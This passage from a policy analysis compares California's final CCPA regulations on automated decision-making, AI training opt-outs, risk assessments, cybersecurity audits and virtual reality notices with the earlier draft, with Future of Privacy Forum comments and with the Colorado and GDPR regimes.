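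Francis and Gluck connect the deletion to criticism that the California Privacy Protection Agency was exceeding its authority, while StateScoop, a news site covering state government technology, attributes it to pressure from Governor Newsom and industry groups not to overregulate the AI market. The Agency says it deleted its definition of artificial intelligence because the rules no longer use the term, and adds that the CCPA and the rules may still apply to personal information processed by AI. This is correct for the CCPA's general duties. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, noted that training certain AI systems could have triggered a risk assessment under the earlier draft, and the CCPA's general duties do not restore that requirement.

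FPF also objected to the phrase "establish individual identity". The draft listed this purpose alongside "physical or biological identification or profiling" but defined only the latter, so businesses could not tell how the two differed. FPF asked the Agency to remove the phrase or define it. According to *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Thompson Coburn, the final trigger refers to verifying identity instead. This is clearer because verifying identity means checking whether a person is who she claims to be, for example when she unlocks an account with her face, whereas identification can mean picking an unknown person out of a crowd. The Agency also specified that "physical or biological identification or profiling" means automated measurement or analysis, and excluded characteristics that cannot reasonably be linked with a particular consumer.

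### Opting out after training

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on 50,000 past job applications and plans to let it reject applicants without human involvement. One of the past applicants opts out a month after training ends.

The draft gave her a right to opt out of training, because the model was capable of making hiring decisions. Under section 7221(n), a business that received such a request after processing had begun had to stop processing her information using that ADMT, and it could not use or retain information the ADMT had already processed. It also had to pass her request on to service providers and others that had received her information for processing with that ADMT.

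The employer could easily delete her application from its files and leave it out of future training, but removing its effect on the existing model is harder. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Each application may change many weights slightly, and usually no particular weight corresponds to her. Deleting all 50,000 applications from the files would not change the model. Some models can reproduce pieces of their training data, so the model may still contain her information.

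If the model's weights contain the applicant's personal information, keeping the model might count as retaining that information. The most direct remedy would be to retrain the model on the other 49,999 applications, and again after the next late opt-out request. If the weights don't contain it, deleting her file might be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) described "ongoing technical and legal uncertainty" on this point. It asked whether section 7221(n) could ever require a developer to retrain a model or only prevented future training on the person's data. FPF put the question neutrally in the body of its letter, but the heading above it asked the Agency to clarify that late requests "do not require retraining".

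Under the final rules, the applicant cannot opt out of training, even if she asks before it begins. The employer must conduct a risk assessment because it intends to use the model for hiring, but she has no say in the result. If she applies for another job there and the model would make the decision, the employer must give her a Pre-use Notice. She may be able to opt out of that decision, unless the employer offers a human appeal or qualifies for the hiring exception. Opting out would keep the model from deciding on her new application but would not undo its training on her old one.

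The California Privacy Protection Agency went well beyond FPF's request. FPF was concerned about training that had already started, and a sentence limiting the opt-out right to future training would have met that concern. The Agency instead removed the right for all training. It says it deleted training from the notice section "to align with the revised scope" of the ADMT rules, which now cover only significant decisions. That explanation doesn't depend on any view about what model weights contain.

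The same question could arise under another part of the CCPA. Under a definition in effect since January 1, 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The CCPA also lets people ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them. If a model could output the applicant's address from her old résumé, she could argue that the employer must alter or retrain the model as well as delete the résumé. Her argument would be harder to make if the model produced only a score for each new applicant. The Agency said the 2025 amendments did not affect the substance of its new rules, so the rules give the employer little help in answering her.

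## Risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and virtual reality notices

The duty to assess risks applies to many businesses that never use ADMT. A business must complete a risk assessment before it starts any of six activities, which Francis and Gluck list in their account of the final rules:

- selling personal information, or sharing it for advertising based on people's activity across different businesses
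- processing sensitive personal information, apart from routine personnel tasks such as payroll and benefits
- using ADMT for a significant decision
- inferring traits such as health or reliability by systematically observing workers, students or applicants
- inferring such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or a place of worship
- training ADMT for significant decisions, or training certain identification and emotion-recognition technologies, on personal information.

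In the comparison chart attached to its 2025 letter, the Future of Privacy Forum called California's fixed list of activities that require a risk assessment an important difference. Colorado requires an assessment whenever processing presents a heightened risk of harm, and its list of activities only gives examples. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. A company that invents a risky new use of data must therefore assess it in Colorado and the EU, but in California only if the use is one of the six on the list. The fixed list does, however, let a California business tell more easily whether it must do an assessment. FPF did not ask the Agency to switch to an open list.

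The November 2024 draft also required risk assessments for profiling through systematic observation of any publicly accessible place, and for profiling for behavioral advertising even when a business used only data from its own site. FPF noted that no other state privacy law required assessments for either. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the first requirement to sensitive locations and deleted the second. In one of the draft's examples, a grocery chain tracks shoppers' phones over Wi-Fi to study how they move through its stores. The chain would have needed an assessment for the tracking itself, but it now needs one only if another trigger applies, such as selling the data.

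### What an assessment contains

An assessment has nine parts. The business identifies its purpose, the categories of personal information, operational details, the benefits, the negative impacts on privacy and the safeguards. It also states whether it will go ahead, who supplied information, and who approved the assessment and when. The business cannot describe its purpose in generic terms such as "to improve our services". The operational details include the sources of the data, how long the business will keep it, roughly how many people it concerns and who else will receive it.

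In its 2023 letter, the Future of Privacy Forum asked the Agency not to prescribe the form of assessments. It feared that a prescribed form would lead businesses to produce duplicate documents for each state, at greater cost and with no gain in privacy, and to treat assessments as "box-checking". It also suggested that the Agency collect sample assessments, templates and other informal guidance, especially for small companies new to assessments. Regulators in Britain, France, Spain, Singapore and New Zealand had already published such material, and the French authority had also built assessment software.

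FPF got only part of the flexibility it wanted. One assessment can cover several similar activities with similar risks, such as a toy shop's birthday and November mailings to the same children. But the required contents are still detailed, and Francis and Gluck call them "highly prescriptive". They contrast California's fixed list of operational details with Colorado's regulations, which let a business decide which details matter and how fully to describe them. The Agency added examples to the rules and said yearly filings would help it see where businesses needed more guidance.

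FPF's 2025 letter objected in particular to making businesses identify one operational detail, "the technology to be used in the processing". FPF said that, read literally, this could cover everything from computer components to pencils, and that the list would change whenever a business bought new equipment. It suggested requiring businesses to identify a technology only if it affected the level of risk, which would still have revealed "especially risky and novel technologies".

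The Agency deleted the requirement instead. The final rules require a business to describe its technology only when it uses ADMT for a significant decision. It must then explain the system's logic and output and how it will use the output. FPF had expressly excluded those ADMT details from its objection, but the deletion still goes further than FPF proposed. For example, under FPF's version, a shopping mall that sells location data collected with Bluetooth beacons would have had to name the beacons but not its office computers. Under the final rules, the mall has no separate duty to name either, although it would struggle to describe its collection method without mentioning the beacons.

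### Weighing risks against benefits

Under section 7154 of the draft rules, a business "must not process" personal information for a listed activity if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. One of the rules' examples is a dating app that plans to send members' ethnicity, medical information and precise location to an analytics company. Suppose the app's owner concludes that the risk of exposure outweighs the benefits unless it first removes names and limits who can see the data. The owner could go ahead only if "risks" meant the risks that remain after those safeguards.

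In its letter, FPF called the draft ambiguous about whether safeguards count when benefits are weighed against risks. It recommended Colorado's wording, which weighs the benefits against the risks "as mitigated by the safeguards". But in the attached chart's row on prohibited processing, FPF wrote that California and Colorado both "explicitly" take safeguards into account. In another row, it described the two states' balancing tests as notably different.

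The letter is more accurate than that row, because section 7154 did not mention safeguards, but the ambiguity was fairly mild. Another section of the draft required businesses to identify how far each safeguard would "eliminate or reduce" the harms, which would have had little point if safeguards did not affect the result. FPF acknowledged that the draft might already assume that they did.

The Agency did not adopt Colorado's wording. It retitled section 7154 "Goal of a Risk Assessment" and replaced the prohibition with the CCPA's stated goal of restricting or prohibiting processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. Francis and Gluck still describe the decision to proceed as contingent on the balancing test, but the section no longer directly prohibits processing that fails it. The Agency could argue that a company that proceeds after an unfavorable result has defeated the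 section's goal or broken the CCPA's separate limits on collecting and using data. Either argument would be harder to make than one based on the draft's prohibition.

In its explanation, the California Privacy Protection Agency says the change puts the requirements and the goal "in one place" and makes the rules easier to read. It does not explain why it removed the ban, and FPF had not asked for the removal.

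Two further cuts make the balancing harder to check. Businesses no longer have to identify how their safeguards address the harms they found. They must still identify the benefits and negative impacts, but they don't have to include either in the "risk assessment report", the document that regulators can demand. If the Agency requested the dating app's report, it would learn the purpose, the data involved, the safeguards and the decision to go ahead. It might not learn what harms the owner expected or what benefits justified them. FPF had valued assessments partly as a way for organizations to demonstrate compliance, but the report may not show whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

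### What regulators receive

The draft would have required businesses to send the Agency an abridged version of each new or updated assessment every year, describing in plain language the activity, its purpose, the categories of data and the safeguards. The highest-ranking executive responsible for the assessments would also have had to certify having reviewed, understood and approved them all. FPF noted in its chart that Colorado had no such yearly filing. It also reported board members' argument, made at earlier meetings, that the filings would help the Agency learn about business practices and amend its rules accordingly.

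Under the final rules, a business reports how many assessments it conducted or updated, in total and for each of the six activities, and which categories of personal information the assessments involved. A responsible executive attests under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The first filing is due on April 1, 2028, and covers 2026 and 2027. Later filings are due each April 1 and cover the previous year.

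The Agency said this change would save businesses time and still let it publish the summary of filings that the CCPA requires. However, the summary will contain little detail. The Agency might learn that a company conducted 12 assessments and that some involved health data, but not why the company used that data or how it protected it. The change largely resolves FPF's 2023 question about how the Agency would protect "millions or more" assessments in transmission and storage, because the Agency will now hold only the reports it requests.

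The draft gave businesses 10 business days to hand over a full assessment on request, compared with 30 days in Colorado. FPF pointed out the difference in its chart but made no recommendation. The Agency changed the deadline to 30 calendar days and cited consistency with Colorado as a reason, saying that this "promotes interoperability". The three regimes still differ in other ways:

| | California's final rules | Colorado Privacy Act regulations | GDPR |
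|---|---|---|---|
| Activities already under way | Assessment due by December 31, 2027 | None for activities from before July 2023, unless the risk changes materially | Not automatic, but EU guidance recommended one |
| Updates | Review every three years; update within 45 days of a material change | As often as appropriate; yearly for profiling behind significant decisions | Review when the risk changes |
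| Regular filing | Yearly counts and attestation | None | None, but a business must consult the regulator about high risks it cannot reduce |
| How long to keep an assessment | Five years, or as long as the processing continues if that is longer | Until three years after the processing ends | No fixed period |

In its chart, FPF described California's retention rule as two years stricter than Colorado's. California's rule is stricter only for short-lived activities, because the two retention periods start at different times. If a business completes an assessment in 2026 and stops the processing in 2036, it can discard the assessment in 2036 under California's rule but must keep it until 2039 under Colorado's.

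FPF also warned in its chart that the draft lacked two protections found in Colorado's statute. One shields assessments from public records requests. The other lets a business give an assessment to the state without waiving attorney-client privilege or the protection for lawyers' work product. FPF said businesses might write less candid assessments without these protections.

The Agency's account of its changes includes neither protection. The Agency did let businesses leave lawyers who gave legal advice off the list of people who contributed to or approved an assessment, but omitting a lawyer's name does not protect the advice. A business could still claim privilege under general law, but it would have no clause in these rules to cite if someone argued that handing over the report had waived that privilege. The practical risk is smaller than under the draft because businesses no longer file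 summaries every year and can leave their analysis of harms out of the report.

### Reusing an assessment from Colorado

In 2023, FPF asked California to accept an assessment made under a comparable law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". Colorado uses the same test for assessments from other jurisdictions. The Agency chose a stricter test: an assessment from another state must contain everything California requires or come with the missing information. The Agency said it wanted to prevent businesses from relying on assessments that were less thorough or protected privacy less.

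Suppose the dating app's owner has already completed a Colorado assessment of its plan to share members' data. That assessment should cover the purpose, the sensitive data, the benefits, the risks and the safeguards, all of which the company can reuse in California. But Colorado gives the company some choice about operational details, so the assessment may omit the approximate number of members affected or what the company will tell them. The company may also need to add the minimum data necessary for its purpose and a statement that it will go ahead with the sharing. Under FPF's test, California might have accepted the Colorado assessment without these additions. Under the final rules, the company must add them in a supplement.

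In its chart, FPF described California and Colorado as "consistent on this issue". Both states allow supplements, but a document with a few gaps can pass Colorado's test and fail California's. The Agency added an example based on Colorado's regulations to the final rules to show businesses how to fill the gaps.

FPF noted that the CCPA covers employees' data, while the Colorado Privacy Act does not. A call center that analyzes recordings to infer how reliable its workers are would therefore need a California risk assessment but would probably have no Colorado assessment to reuse.

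### Who audits cybersecurity, and who signs

Fewer businesses have to conduct cybersecurity audits. A business must conduct one if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A business whose gross revenue exceeds the CCPA's inflation-adjusted threshold must also conduct one if, in the previous year, it processed the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households or the sensitive personal information of at least 50,000 consumers. The Agency left these conditions unchanged from the draft.

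The draft gave every such business 24 months to complete its first audit. The final rules set the deadline by annual gross revenue:

| Annual gross revenue | First audit report due |
|---|---|
| More than $100 million | April 1, 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | April 1, 2029 |
| Less than $50 million | April 1, 2030 |

Each audit covers 12 months ending on January 1, and the business then has three months to finish the report. A business with $200 million in revenue must have its security audited for all of 2027. The Agency reasoned that larger businesses could better afford to go first, and that smaller ones would benefit from their experience and from a larger supply of trained auditors. After the first round, audits are annual.

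The auditor can be an employee or an outsider but must be independent and base the findings mainly on evidence, such as documents and tests, not on management's assurances. According to Francis and Gluck, the rules list 18 components of a security program for the auditor to consider. Commenters wanted the Agency to count following a recognized security framework as compliance. The Agency refused because a business can follow a framework without an independent audit, but it allowed businesses to reuse an existing audit that meets California's requirements.

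FPF made one recommendation on cybersecurity audits, suggesting that the Agency consider having someone with relevant authority in cybersecurity sign the certification for every business. The draft required a member of the board of directors to certify that he or she had reviewed and understood the findings or, if the business had no board, allowed a senior executive responsible for cybersecurity to sign. FPF thought a board member might be able to confirm that the business had received an audit or that the audit was complete, but was unlikely to be the best person to certify that they understood it.

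The Agency moved the certification to a member of the executive management team who is directly responsible for the business's compliance with the audit rules and knows enough about the audit to give accurate information. This person certifies under penalty of perjury that the business completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor. The Agency said it made the change in response to comments that opposed requiring a board member to sign. The change is close to FPF's suggestion, except that the executive need not run cybersecurity.

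The Agency also removed the board from the rest of the process, which FPF had not requested. Under the draft, the business had to report the audit to its board, and an internal auditor also answered to the board. Now the report goes to an executive in charge of the cybersecurity program. The highest-ranking internal auditor answers to an executive who is not in charge of that program, which protects the auditor from the people whose work is under review. But the rules no longer ensure that the board hears about an audit that finds the company has underfunded its security.

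### Notices in virtual reality

FPF's last recommendation concerned two notices that the CCPA already requires. One tells people they can opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information, and the other tells them they can limit the use of their sensitive information. The draft would have required businesses to show people both notices "before the consumer enters the augmented or virtual reality environment".

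FPF argued that "environment" could mean either a single app or everything a headset displays. A headset immerses its wearer as soon as it starts, before any app opens, so under the broader reading a business might have to give the notice on a separate device. A person might also discover a business while already in virtual reality, for example in a virtual app store, and would then have to leave, read the notice and come back. FPF doubted that this interruption would make notices more effective. It thought a well-designed notice inside virtual reality could work at least as well as a conventional one, and asked the Agency to regulate the quality of notices instead of their format.

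The final rules give businesses more choice by letting them present the notice either when a person enters the virtual environment, or before or when the person encounters the business there. A shop in a virtual mall can now show its notice at its own entrance. The Agency explained that people may first encounter a business inside the environment, as FPF had described. It also wanted to let businesses combine these notices with the Notice at Collection, so that people would see fewer notices and be more likely to read them.

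This settles FPF's complaint about timing, but the California Privacy Protection Agency did not add a standard for how well a notice in virtual reality must inform people. The Agency may soon revise its general approach to notices, since its *November 5* (2026) board meeting materials include recommendations on a preliminary rulemaking about notices and disclosures.
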